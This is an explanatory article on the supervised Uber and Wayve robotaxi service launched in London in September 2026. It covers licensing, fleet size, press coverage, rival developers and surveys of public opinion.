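# How London received Uber's first robotaxis, and the European debate on self-driving cars

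## What Uber and Wayve launched in London on 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026 Uber, the American ride-hailing company, began offering Londoners rides in self-driving cars with a trained, licensed driver behind the wheel who can take over. The driving software comes from Wayve, a British company that Alex Kendall co-founded in 2017 while studying for a doctorate at Cambridge. Newspapers mostly called the cars robotaxis, meaning self-driving cars for hire, though people dispute whether the word fits a car with somebody at the wheel. The companies used the term "supervised autonomous rides".

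Uber and Wayve launched with only about 15 cars in a city of more than nine million people. Much of the argument around the launch concerns the driverless service they want to offer next, which would carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel. They did not have permission for that in September.

### Who does what

Uber owns and operates the cars and Wayve supplies the software, as The Next Web reported in *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, must license the operator, the driver and the vehicle, which the companies call a "triple-lock", according to TaxiPoint's *Wayve autonomous vehicles handed private hire operators licence by TfL*. Uber already had its operator's licence. The cars had to pass an inspection against TfL's vehicle and safety standards, and they run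 under a national code of practice for trials of automated vehicles.

London has two classes of car for hire. A black cab is a licensed taxi, which passengers may hail in the street. Its driver has passed the Knowledge, a test that requires memorising more than 100 square miles of streets, according to a New York Times report that The Irish Times ran as *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026). A private hire vehicle, or minicab, may only take passengers who have booked it, and a request in an app counts as a booking. Uber's London cars are private hire vehicles. TfL classed the Wayve cars the same way, so the law requires a licensed driver in the seat.

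That person is the safety driver, who watches the road and takes the controls when the software needs help or seems about to need it. On a press drive two days before the launch, the New York Times reporter saw the driver's hands resting in his lap while the car steered itself past Westminster Abbey and through roadworks. Olivia Solon of Bloomberg, cited in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), rode the same week and described the driver's hands hovering over the wheel. During a separate demonstration for the news agency AFP, the driver briefly took control at a junction near Big Ben.

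To remove the safety driver, a company needs an Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit, the national permit for carrying passengers in automated vehicles. The government's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the scheme, and in London TfL must also consent before the government can issue a permit. The day after the launch, Popa reported that no operator had completed even the first stage in London.

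### A ride from request to rating

When a customer requests one of three ordinary ride types in the Uber app (UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort), the app may assign a Wayve car if one is free, but customers cannot order one specifically. They can improve their chances beforehand by turning on the switch for autonomous vehicles under "Ride Preferences" in the app's settings, which adds them to what Uber calls its interest list. More than 140,000 people had signed up by the launch, according to Uber (2026).

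The app shows riders when they have been matched with a Wayve car, and they can accept it or switch to an ordinary car at any point before it arrives. The fare appears up front. City AM's *Uber launches ‘autonomous’ cabs in London* reports that a Wayve car costs the same as the ride type the customer requested.

When the car pulls up, the rider unlocks the doors from the phone and gets in. *Uber, Wayve Launch London's First Robotaxi Service*, from Arise News, reports that the first British journalist to travel as a paying customer had a 30-second safety briefing at this point. Inside, the rider can start the trip and then watch the car's planned path on a touchscreen, which Uber designed and which works in 64 languages. At the end, the rider can rate the vehicle out of five, much as with a human driver. The app does not prompt for a tip, although a person sits at the wheel throughout the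 trip.

Wayve (2026) announced that the service covers all of London except the airports. *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* (Hürriyet Daily News) specifies that this rules out journeys both to and from them. Uber's information page for London adds that the request must come from an "eligible location". This may refer only to the airport rule, or there may be smaller gaps in the coverage. The area is still large for so few cars. Uber's robotaxi service in Dallas, which uses Avride's cars, began with nine square miles.

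### How Wayve's software differs from systems that use detailed maps

The older way to build a self-driving car relies on a high-definition (HD) map. Before the service opens, the company surveys the streets with sensor-equipped cars and maps the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights in fine detail. The self-driving car works out its exact position on this map, detects whatever is moving around it, predicts where those things will go, and chooses a path, partly by rules that engineers have written by hand. The service normally stops at the edge of the mapped area, a boundary known as a geofence. In London the nearest example is Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It has spent months mapping the city with staffed vehicles, as Arise News reported, and its cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The contrast with Wayve is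 one of degree, because a mapped system can also contain a lot of machine learning. Waymo describes its own software as "trained" to anticipate what other road users will do.

The Wayve AI Driver is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting a very large number of internal values using examples of driving. Wayve trains it "end to end", meaning that it turns sensor data into driving decisions without a stage of hand-written rules in between. The cars carry six cameras, a radar and a computer in the boot, according to an Independent story that Newswav republished, and the software works from live sensor data and needs no HD map made in advance. The advantage is that a new city should need no survey. When they announced the London plan, Wayve and Uber pointed to a tour on which a single version of the software had driven in 90 cities in 90 days. The drawback is that when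 the car brakes or pulls out, engineers may have no written rule to look up that explains why. London is a weak test of the claim that the software can drive anywhere, because Wayve has been training and testing it on London's streets since 2018.

### How many cars there are

Press reports gave several sizes for the fleet, but the firmest number is 15. On 5 August, Caroline Russell described TfL's approval as covering "up to 15 vehicles" on trial for a year, in the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Russell chairs that committee, whose elected members scrutinise the Mayor and TfL on transport. Her figure was a maximum, but the New York Times and CBS News, in *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026), both reported 15 cars at the launch.

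*Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*, an AFP report carried by Naharnet, put the number of authorised cars at 15. That is consistent with the "under 20" given by Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, in an Associated Press story that Newsday (2026) carried at the launch. But in the AFP report, Wendy Lee, Uber's head of product, said the number would be "in the order of dozens to start". Dozens of cars on the first day would have broken the terms of the approval, so Lee was presumably speaking loosely or meant the whole opening phase.

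*Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026), published by the local news site The Londoner on 10 September, gives the lowest figure for the launch, 12 cars. This is below the ceiling of 15, and the difference might be cars that had licences but were not in service, though this is a guess. In June, Victor Charoonsophonsak of Wayve had told The Verge to expect even fewer at the start, a "mid-to-high single-digit" number, in a story reproduced in techyes' *Uber wayve robotaxi interest list launch london*.

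TfL allowed 15 cars, and probably 12 to 15 were at work in the first week. Kersley compared the fleet with the 45,000 other licensed drivers on Uber's London app. By that count, there was about one Wayve car for every 3,000 drivers. The interest list alone had more than 9,000 people per car, so it was normal for a customer not to see one in September.

### From announcement to launch, and since

Uber partnered with Wayve and invested in it in 2024 (Sandle, 2026, *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis*). The London service gave its first public rides almost fifteen months after its announcement.

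- 10 June 2025: Wayve and Uber announced that they would run trials in London of "Level 4" vehicles, the industry's term for cars that can do all the driving within set limits without human help. On the same day the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, brought the start of commercial self-driving pilots forward to spring 2026. An AFP report in Fortune (2025) already described a service that would begin with a human in the driver's seat and become driverless later. The safety driver was therefore part of the plan from the beginning.
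- 15 May 2026: The APS permit scheme opened, which gave operators a legal route to carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel.
- 8 June 2026: Uber opened the interest list in its app, on the date that Miller (2026) gives in *Uber Launches Interest List for Wayve’s Autonomous Vehicles in London*. The companies were then hoping to launch within months and still needed regulatory approval, according to City AM's *Uber and Wayve open waitlist for London robotaxis*.
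- Early August 2026: TfL granted the private hire licences, and the news was public by 5 August. Uber said that it would invite some people from the interest list to take pilot rides later in the summer, before the full launch.
- 3 September 2026: The service opened to the public. Uber's own announcement bears the date 2 September, probably because its head office in San Francisco is eight hours behind London.
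- October 2026: The London Assembly Transport Committee published *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the result of its inquiry into driverless services. TfL had said that it would issue guidance on how it will decide whether to consent to them, but had given no date for it.

The spring 2026 date for driverless pilots passed without one in London, and the companies, TfL and the press give different reasons for the delay. The supervised service seems unchanged. Uber said at the launch that it would add cars as demand, readiness and regulation allowed, but there appears to have been no announcement of a larger fleet or airport trips by early December 2026. TfL's approval lasts a year, so it should come up for renewal in August 2027, or in September if the year runs from the first public rides.

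## Whether a car with a driver counts as a robotaxi

The word "robotaxi" has no settled definition. The London Assembly's *The rise of Robotaxis in London* (2026) uses it for ride-hailing vehicles that "can largely drive themselves without human input". The word "largely" allows for somebody at the wheel. Many people use "robotaxi" only for cars with an empty driver's seat. The disagreement is over who does the driving, who is legally responsible for it, and whether a person has to be aboard. For the London cars, some of the answers support the label and others don't.

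### Three tests of the word

Uber's cars can be compared with ordinary cars that have driver assistance at one extreme and cars with no driver at the other. Ford sells driver assistance for the Mustang Mach-E, the same model that Uber uses. Since 2023, British owners have been able to pay for BlueCruise, which steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead on approved stretches of motorway while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver must keep watching the road, and a camera checks that they do. Waymo runs cars in the United States that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

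| | Uber's Wayve cars in London | Mach-E with driver assistance | Waymo's driverless cars in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the driving? | The software, unless the safety driver takes over | The driver, with help from software on some roads | The software |
| Who is legally responsible? | The licensed driver, throughout the trip | The driver | The company, under rules that vary by state |
| Must a person be aboard? | Yes, in the driver's seat | Yes, in the driver's seat | No |

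The London cars are close to Waymo's if the test is who does the driving. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reported in August that the cars "will do the driving" while the licensed driver oversees the trip. Wayve's software can do far more than BlueCruise, which works only on motorways, because it handles junctions, roundabouts and roadworks. But a London robotaxi still needs a driver, as a private car does, and legal responsibility is the same for both.

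Watching the road is part of driving, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the main British law on self-driving vehicles, reflects this. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. A safety driver does this kind of monitoring, so a "supervised autonomous ride" is not autonomous under the Act.

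Engineers instead follow SAE International, which defines the levels of automation and classifies a system by what its makers designed it to do. A prototype designed for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. Wayve's description of "L4-capable vehicles", in a February release that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan also published, fits this convention. The government's older definition, which TfL (2025) quotes in its policy on automated vehicles, is also based on capability and covers a vehicle that can safely drive itself "with no human input" for all or part of a journey.

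These definitions explain how Noble (2026), in *Robotaxis*, a guide for the website Londonist, could write in August that Britain was "not yet at level three" while Wayve was calling its cars Level 4. Noble was describing what was in use, while Wayve meant what it had designed its cars to do. A design goal is weak evidence of what a car can do, so until somebody removes the driver, the public has to take the claim that the cars are "capable" largely on trust.

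### What TfL licensed

In June a BBC feature, *London's driverless revolution*, asked whether a car driven by AI and supervised by a safety driver could be licensed as a minicab under the existing rules. TfL replied that a vehicle could still be licensed for private hire if it "retains a driver who is responsible for the driving task". Anyone modifying a licensed vehicle would have to submit the changes to TfL, which would need to be sure they added no risk for passengers. The BBC said discussions were continuing.

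Two months later TfL licensed the Wayve cars on that basis, and Highways Magazine reported that the licences require a human driver to be present. Popa explains that the driver remains legally responsible for the car for the whole journey, even while the software is steering. A safety driver therefore has the same responsibility as any other minicab driver, and if the software jumped a red light, the police would presumably question the driver first.

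This is awkward for the companies. They could use the minicab route because, in law, each car has an ordinary responsible driver, but they then advertised the service as one in which the car drives itself. Both descriptions are accurate, but they use different tests of what a robotaxi is.

To grant the licence, TfL had to be satisfied that the modified car was safe as a minicab with a driver in it, which is an easier question than whether the software can drive safely alone. Even a year of faultless trips under this licence would not allow Uber to run a driverless service, which needs an APS permit under a separate process. Private hire law requires a driver, and TfL notes that the national code of practice for trials also requires a safety driver or operator who is ready and able to override the vehicle.

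Philip Lewis's *Driverless cars in London* (2026), a paper for the London Assembly's research unit, identifies liability after an accident as a key legal question about automated vehicles, along with how a human driver can safely take over. In the supervised service the driver remains responsible, so nobody has yet had to work out how to divide responsibility between Uber, Wayve and Ford. The handover is still a practical problem, because the driver has to notice trouble in time, however well the software has been driving.

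### How the press described the launch

The companies emphasised autonomy in their joint headline, "first-ever autonomous rides in the UK", and used the word "supervised" in the first sentence below it. Uber explained further down that a licensed driver is "onboard to oversee the trip". Most news outlets also ran headlines that were less cautious than their stories.

In a sample of twelve launch headlines, four mentioned the safety driver. The Next Web had "with a safety driver in every car", Axios' *Robotaxis arrive in London* added "with humans still behind the wheel", and CBS News used almost the same phrase. The fourth, from the technology site Engadget, was *Uber launches first robotaxis in London (with human supervisors)* (Bonk, 2026). City AM hinted at a problem by putting "autonomous" in quotation marks. The other seven gave no sign of a driver, and a reader who saw only those would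 reasonably have expected an empty driver's seat.

The wire agencies, whose stories other outlets reprint, were all among the seven. Their text was much clearer than their headlines.

- Reuters: Sandle's story ran under a headline about "London's first robotaxis". The first detail after the opening paragraph was that a licensed operator would monitor the car.
- AFP: The story in Naharnet had "London's first robotaxi service" as its headline and a "human supervisor behind the wheel" in its first sentence.
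- AP: Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) had a summary that called the technology "already available in many U.S. cities". In the version that Newsday carried, the person behind the wheel arrives in the fourth paragraph, just after a reminder that American and Chinese robotaxis have no human driver.

The Verge's *Uber beats Waymo as first to launch robotaxis in London* mentioned the safety drivers in its opening paragraph. The page summary of Michelle Lewis's *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* (2026), published by the electric-vehicle site Electrek, ended with "but drivers remain on board".

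The New York Times report, as republished by The Irish Times, had the widest gap between headline and article. The headline, which The Irish Times may have written itself, referred to "driverless robotaxis", while the article described a "safety testing period" with a safety driver in each car. The article also wrongly implies that these cars have no driver when it says Uber will send "a car with a driver" to customers who decline a robotaxi. City AM made a similar mistake when it wrote that customers could rate "driverless vehicles".

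*You can now order a self-driving taxi in London* (Feilden, 2026), in the listings magazine Time Out, was probably the most misleading version for a general reader in London. Neither the headline nor the line beneath it mentions a driver, and the photograph is captioned "Wayve driverless car in London". The headline is also wrong about "order", since the app matches riders with cars, and about "taxi", since the car is a minicab. Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences* (2026) had mentioned the minicab licences in its headline a month earlier.

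A week after the launch, Kersley drew the opposite conclusion to Time Out from much the same facts, in an article for The Londoner on why driverless taxis were *not* coming to London this year. The first invitations to the companies' launch party had promised "autonomous rides in the city for the first time", but Kersley wrote that guests were really celebrating the arrival of autonomous cars "with a driver sitting in the front seat". The two headlines can both be right, because a car may drive itself without being driverless. Many of the other reports did not make this distinction.

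### Driver assistance, or the first stage of something else

The Next Web gave the most sceptical reading. Its headline referred to a "robotaxi service", but the article argued that until the companies have a driverless permit, this is "a driver-assistance service with a very sophisticated assistant". It also judged the London service "a generation behind" Waymo, which was already running without drivers in 14 American cities.

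The driver-assistance label is legally accurate, because the driver remains responsible, as in any car with cruise control. But it understates what Wayve's software can do, since no ordinary assistance system sold in Britain will take a passenger across central London and handle the junctions on the way. The comparison with Waymo is harder to dismiss. Wayve had not yet shown that it could run a public service without a driver in any city, and its planned pilot with Uber and Nissan in Tokyo also has a safety driver. eWeek's *Uber’s London Robotaxi Waitlist Signals a Bigger Autonomous Ride-Hailing Push* had placed Wayve "far behind Waymo" before the launch. However, Waymo gained its lead on American streets and had not carried a paying passenger in London, with or without a driver.

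The driver is there for safety as well as legal reasons. Popa calls the reason "legal rather than technical", and TfL's licence would require a driver however good the software was. But that doesn't show that the software could do without one. When the operator took over near Big Ben during AFP's demonstration, Kaity Fischer, Wayve's head of business development, told the agency, "This is exactly why we start with safety operators behind the wheel."

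Wayve's fuller reply is that a company needs supervised rides before it can remove the driver. In a CNN report carried by the Texas station KVIA in June, Fischer argued that these rides would "prove safety" and "build trust", and that they would give Wayve a track record before the drivers left. They would also help it assemble a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Fischer gave no strict timeline for removing the drivers.

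Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research at the University of Warwick, also supports starting with supervised rides. After TfL granted the licences, he said in the university's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments* that the immediate value of this stage "lies in the safety evidence it can generate", because nobody can assume that technology tested elsewhere is ready for London. On launch day, he called the gradual rollout "both responsible and realistic" in the university's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026), and said that supervision would let the companies learn in a controlled way.

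Waymo's history supports this reply. When it opened its first paid service, in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, the cars had trained drivers behind the wheel, and it did not offer fully driverless rides to the general public there until October 2020. Uber's history is less encouraging. It began carrying passengers in its own self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in 2016, also with safety drivers. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020 without having removed the drivers. So a supervised service may be the first stage of a driverless one, or it may be as far as the project gets. A passenger cannot tell which from the ride. How often the safety drivers have to take over, and how fast that number falls, would be much better evidence.

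### Where Waymo and Baidu stood in London

In October 2025, Waymo (2025) promised rides in London "with no human behind the wheel" in 2026. It began autonomous driving in the city in April 2026 with "trained specialists" in the driver's seat, after its staff had driven tens of thousands of miles there by hand. Unlike Wayve, Waymo has not carried the public during this stage. Arise News reported that Waymo does not intend to launch a service with a human behind the wheel.

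This choice means that Waymo's London service cannot open until it has a driverless permit, and its dates have slipped. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026) reported in mid-September that Waymo's timetable had put commercial service in London in that month, and that no permit existed. By then Waymo was telling AFP that it meant to carry passengers without a driver by the end of the year, if the government approved. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Waymo confirmed on 24 September that it would use the APS route but gave no launch date, TfL reported on 21 October that no operator had requested its consent, and there was still no permit at the start of November, two months before Waymo's target.

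Baidu, the Chinese technology company, runs robotaxis in several Chinese cities under the name Apollo Go. In London it is working with the American ride-hailing company Lyft and Lyft's European division, Freenow. Their trials began in July 2026, according to Noble. Like Waymo, they were testing without passengers when Uber launched. Lyft told AFP that it was waiting for TfL's guidance and that the service should open in 2027.

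In the autumn of 2026, all three developers had cars on London's streets with somebody in the driver's seat, but only Wayve's were taking passengers. That made Wayve the first of the three to learn how Londoners use such a service. But Waymo still had far more experience of running one with nobody at the wheel, having covered 170 million miles that way in the United States by April.

### First at what, and where

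Almost every account of the launch called it a first of some kind. Some of these claims are false, usually because they leave out a qualifying word or two.

If a supervised car counts as a robotaxi, AFP is right that Wayve beat Waymo and Baidu to carrying the London public in robotaxis. The party invitation's wording, "autonomous rides in the city for the first time", was too broad, because Heathrow Airport already had small driverless pods that carry passengers on their own track. Noble recommended them in August as the best bet for anyone who wanted an immediate, fully automated ride in London. Uber and Wayve added a self-driving car that the public could book on ordinary roads.

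Wayve called the launch the first time that autonomous trips were available in the United Kingdom, and Uber's version added "to the public". But in 2023 operators in Scotland launched what TfL describes as the world's first full-sized self-driving bus service, which was open to the public and also had a safety driver. The bus therefore offered autonomous trips three years before the London cars, unless having a safety driver means a trip isn't autonomous, in which case the London cars don't offer them yet either. The companies' narrower claim, to have the "UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service", avoids this problem because passengers can't hail a bus through an app and choose where it goes.

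Sandle called London the second European city where Uber offers robotaxis. The first was Zagreb, where Uber's service opened in August, also with a person on board. In June, AFP had expected London to be first (*Uber and Wayve set to launch first UK robotaxis in summer*).

The boldest and least accurate claim was the title of a June 2026 article in the British weekly Asian Voice, *London set for world's first commercial driverless taxi*. It was wrong about "driverless", and also about "first", because American and Chinese companies had been selling driverless rides for years. The article's opening sentence predicted only that London would be the first city in the world to use Wayve's technology for commercial journeys, which turned out to be correct.

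### What a car with a paid driver cannot show about cost

Much of the commercial case for robotaxis rests on not having to pay a driver, which the London service cannot test because its cars still have one. The Next Web put the running cost of a supervised car at roughly that of a normal minicab. The cost may well be higher, because each car also carries extra sensors and a computer, and its driver has had special training. Riders pay no extra, so the companies presumably cover any additional cost.

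Robotaxis save on staff costs only when one person supervises several cars at once. If a supervisor costs £20 an hour, to take a round number, the hourly staff cost per car is £20 when that person supervises one car and £2 when they supervise ten. In London each robotaxi has its own driver, as a minicab does, and that cannot change while the law requires a driver in every car.

Driverless service also brings costs that don't show up while a safety driver is in the car. Somebody has to help a car that gets stuck, collect one that breaks down, and clean up after passengers, and the company has to pay for this out of what it saves on drivers. The trial's best indication of these costs is probably how often the safety drivers take over, because many of those moments would otherwise lead to a call to a remote helper or a car stopped in the road, but 15 cars can give only a rough estimate.

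None of this makes the trial a failure by Uber's stated aims. Uber's Sarfraz Maredia told Reuters that the launch would "build credibility with consumers as well as with the government", without promising cheaper rides. Noble knew of no plan to price robotaxis differently from human-driven cars, and guessed that the companies might cut fares at first to attract passengers. Because such a discount would reflect how much the companies were willing to spend to win customers, Londoners could not tell from it whether the cars were cheaper to run.

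## Whether Londoners want to ride

When the service opened, more than 140,000 people had joined Uber's interest list. In June, the polling company YouGov had found that 42% of Londoners opposed driverless taxis in the city and 29% supported them. Press reports have treated both figures as measures of public acceptance, but that phrase covers several attitudes:

- Curiosity, which may need no more than one trip to satisfy it.
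- Willingness to accept a supervised ride, with a licensed driver at the wheel.
- Willingness to get into a car with an empty driver's seat.
- Support for allowing driverless service in London, whether or not one would use it.

People can hold one of these attitudes without the others. Someone who joined the list out of curiosity may switch to an ordinary car when the app offers a Wayve one. A regular passenger may want the service banned because a relative drives a minicab. People who will never book a robotaxi still have reason to care whether London allows them, because cyclists, for example, have to share the road with them.

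### Uber's interest list

Uber promised people who joined the list better odds of getting a Wayve car, updates, and a chance of early access. Joining is free and requires no commitment, so the list is good evidence of curiosity but weaker evidence that people will accept a supervised ride. It is hardly evidence about driverless rides, because the companies had always planned to start with safety drivers.

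Arise News mistakenly called Uber's interest list "a survey conducted through its London app", with more than 100,000 responses from customers who would choose a self-driving taxi. The list had only a button for joining, so customers who disliked the idea could not say no, as they could in a survey. *Wayve and Uber advance autonomous ride services in London* (2026), from the trade publication AutoTechInsight, correctly describes the figure as the number of people on an interest list.

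Uber has also not said how many customers saw the invitation, so the share who joined is unknown. It would be half if 280,000 people saw the invitation and 4% if 3.5 million did.

The list kept growing, passing 100,000 names by early August, about two months after it opened, and 140,000 by the launch. That is very roughly 1,700 new names a day in the first two months and 1,400 a day in the third. However, Uber gave only round minimums, and the licences brought fresh publicity in August.

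Fifteen cars would take a long time to give everyone on the list a ride. If every car made 20 trips a day, each carrying one new person from the list, they would make 300 trips a day. At that rate, it would take about 333 days to give 100,000 people one ride each, and about 467 days for 140,000. TfL's approval lasts a year, enough time for 109,500 trips, which is about 30,000 too few for 140,000 people.

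Most of these assumptions are generous. Cars need charging and repairs, some riders will ride again, and some trips will go to people who never joined the list. Friends on the list may share a car, though, which would shorten the wait. If 12 cars each made 10 trips a day, giving all 140,000 people on the list one ride would take more than three years.

So the cars could be busy all year without showing that most Londoners want them. Phil Farrelly, a black-cab driver whom the New York Times interviewed for the report in The Irish Times, predicted that the robotaxi "will be a novelty" in London. Uber could fill its cars with first-time riders throughout the trial, which would make it hard to tell whether demand will last.

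### The YouGov poll for the London Assembly

YouGov surveyed 1,053 London residents aged 18 and over online between 12 and 19 June 2026 for the London Assembly and the Greater London Authority (GLA), the city's government. It weighted the answers to match London's adult population, but the results are still subject to sampling error, as the GLA notes in *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles (June 2026)*. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about three percentage points on a single figure and about five on the 13-point gap between opposition and support, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

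The GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) gives the full results. YouGov described autonomous passenger vehicles as self-driving cars operated for a ridesharing company, "also known as driverless taxis or robotaxis". It asked whether people supported or opposed their use in London "in principle", and how likely they would be to use one if available.

| Answer | Use of the vehicles in London | Using one personally |
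|---|---|---|
| Strongly support / very likely | 7% | 7% |
| Tend to support / fairly likely | 22% | 22% |
| Neither | 23% | Not an option |
| Tend to oppose / fairly unlikely | 19% | 22% |
| Strongly oppose / very unlikely | 23% | 39% |
| Don't know | 6% | 11% |

Neither question mentioned a safety driver, so the poll is evidence about driverless service. It came almost three months before the public could ride in the supervised cars. There seems to be no comparable poll of Londoners about supervised rides, or any since the launch.

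Among Londoners, 29% supported driverless taxis and 29% expected to use them, but these were not necessarily the same people. About 61% were unlikely to use one and only 42% opposed them, so at least 19% would probably not ride but did not object to the service. Part of that difference may come from the answer options, since people without a firm view could choose "neither" only on the question about support.

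Support was higher among men, people aged 35 to 49, Asian Londoners, inner Londoners and private renters, and these groups were also more likely to say they would ride. Support was also higher among people in the ABC1 social grades (households in professional, managerial and clerical work), but the GLA does not list them among the groups more likely to use the cars.

YouGov also asked people to choose up to three main concerns:

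- 48% chose the vehicle's ability to respond to unexpected situations, 41% road danger and 39% technical failure.
- 28% chose the absence of a human driver, and another 28% the newness of the technology.
- 25% chose job losses, for example among taxi and private hire drivers.
- 13% chose hacking, 12% cost, 7% privacy and 6% congestion.

Only 4% had no concerns. Women were more likely to choose road danger as a concern, while White and disabled Londoners were more likely to choose unexpected situations. Respondents could choose at most three concerns, so the results probably leave out some of their worries. Privacy ranked near the bottom, yet 73% had little or no trust in the companies to collect and analyse their personal data.

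A safety driver at least partly addresses several of the most common concerns, because someone is there to deal with the unexpected. The share of Londoners who oppose the supervised service is therefore probably below 42%, though this is a guess.

The Assembly published the results on 14 July as *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026). Caroline Russell, who chairs its Transport Committee, called the strength of opposition "concerning". She wanted TfL and the Department for Transport (DfT), which is responsible for the law on automated vehicles, to take the results seriously. The headline was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate to say that 58% of Londoners did not oppose robocabs, a total that includes supporters, people in the middle and people who didn't know.

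In August, Russell told the London Assembly's press office that TfL's approval of the supervised cars was "not entirely unexpected", but that the Assembly's Transport Committee would not expect TfL to consent to full autonomous operation "at this stage". In its October report, the committee wrote of a public demand for "a higher reassurance of safety". The poll fits that better than it fits a demand for a ban, since only 23% were strongly opposed. Uber's Sarfraz Maredia similarly told the New York Times that acceptance would depend on "proving that it's safe and proving that it's reliable".

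### How the list and the poll can both be right

London has roughly seven million adults. If YouGov's figures are right, about two million of them think they would use a driverless taxi, including about half a million who think it very likely. Nearly three million oppose the vehicles. A list of 140,000 is a small fraction of the two million, and a list that long would still be possible if opposition were twice as high.

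The list is equal to about 2% of London's adults, so a representative sample of 1,053 would include only about 21 people from it. Even if all 21 were enthusiastic, they could not change the overall result much. Uber's launch announcement gave the number of people on the list and invited customers who were "excited about riding" to join. It didn't present the list as evidence of what the average Londoner thinks, so the list doesn't conflict with the poll.

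The list may matter more to Uber for now than the poll, because a company with 15 cars needs only a few hundred willing passengers a day and can ignore everybody else. TfL and the government also have to consider the people who will never ride.

### The HPI survey, and why polls disagree

A survey by HPI, a company that checks the histories of used cars, gives a bleaker picture. *London watchdog investigates robotaxi plans amid public safety concerns* (Visavadia, 2026) reported in May that almost four in five people in London would not feel comfortable in a driverless vehicle and that only 21% trusted the technology. More than a third doubted that it was reliable enough for public use. Press reports of the survey leave out a lot, and Visavadia gave neither the survey's date nor its sample size.

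The figures probably come from an HPI survey of more than 2,000 adults across the UK. The technology site IoT World Today had covered that survey by November 2024, under the more cheerful headline *Survey Shows UK Drivers Are Warming Up to Driverless Cars*. London was the most accepting place, at 22%, which leaves 78% and matches Visavadia's "almost four in five". If this is the same survey, the result that made London sound hostile in 2026 originally showed that it was more accepting than anywhere else in the country.

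HPI found that 28% of men and 16% of women would be happy to use a driverless car. Among people aged 18 to 26, 33% were comfortable with the idea, compared with 12% of those over 65. IoT World Today uses "trust", "happy to use" and "comfortable" interchangeably, so it is hard to tell what HPI asked. If HPI sampled the regions in proportion to their populations, about 270 of its respondents lived in London, which gives a margin of error of about five points for the city. YouGov's poll deserves much more weight because it is newer, includes about four times as many Londoners and has published question wording.

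National survey results vary widely with the wording of the question. Go.Compare, a price-comparison site, questioned 2,000 UK adults in January and found that 46% would not feel safe in a driverless taxi, according to GB News' *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon* (2026). YouGov surveyed 1,000 adults and found that 59% would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances and that 79% had little or no trust in them. So at least a fifth of YouGov's respondents distrusted driverless taxis but did not rule out feeling comfortable in one.

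The Harris Poll UK uses the term "Autonomous Acceptance Gap" for the difference between what people say they would do and how comfortable they feel about it. Its article *We'll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them* opens with the writer's ride in a Waymo in Los Angeles, where the writer took longer to trust the car emotionally than intellectually. A survey question about trust will therefore tend to make the public look more hostile than one about trying a ride.

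YouGov's national survey also found that 85% of respondents would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one if price and convenience were the same. Uber may eventually offer a similar choice, but its London service does not yet test that preference because the cars still have a human driver.

The supervised cars also lack two benefits that people hope for from driverless taxis. In *UK consumers don’t fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them*, The Harris Poll UK reported that 50% expected lower fares and 37% liked the idea of fewer awkward or unwanted interactions with drivers. Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026) found that a slim majority of UK adults could identify at least one benefit of driverless cars, but the most common single answer was that there were none. Opinium did that poll for the launch of the Institute for Driverless Transport.

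Only one of these surveys covers having a person at the wheel in any detail. Startline, a car finance company, found that 65% of respondents were hesitant about driverless taxis, London Loves Business reported in June in *Driverless taxis face public trust hurdle as London trials expand* (2026). A third would prefer a human operator to be present in case something went wrong, according to Self Driving Cars 360's copy of the story. This suggests that a safety driver would reassure many people, but it does not show how many would then ride.

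Strong opinions may also be becoming more common on both sides. YouGov data in Highways News' *Survey suggests fivefold increase in Londoners feeling “very safe” in driverless cars* show that the share of Londoners who would feel "very safe" as passengers rose from 2% in 2020 to 10% in 2024, while the share who would feel "very unsafe" rose from 23% to 26%. In March 2026 BMG polled 1,540 people across Great Britain, and Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis* reported that a clear majority wanted the government and regulators to act before the services grew.

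### What people said after riding

Almost all the published accounts of rides come from journalists and politicians, and most of the rides took place before the launch. Every car had somebody in the driver's seat.

- 2025, press preview: Zoe Kleinman crossed central London in a Wayve car for the BBC's *UK driverless cars coming in 2027*, with Andrew Macdonald of Uber beside her.
- February 2026, demonstration: The Associated Press rode a three-mile loop in north London "without any problems", in a story that Fortune (2026) carried. The only rough moment came when a traffic light changed and the car braked firmly, jolting the passengers forward.
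- June 2026, demonstration: Members of the London Assembly took a 15-minute ride in Islington. Russell called it smooth and "really quite dull", according to PHTM's *London politicians trial driverless taxis in Islington* (2026), and praised the car for keeping to speed limits, leaving cyclists enough room and watching out for pedestrians.
- 1 September 2026, press preview: The New York Times reporter mentioned no intervention by the safety driver on the drive past Westminster Abbey.
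- 1 September 2026, demonstration: AFP's ride included the brief intervention near Big Ben, which Hürriyet Daily News also reported.
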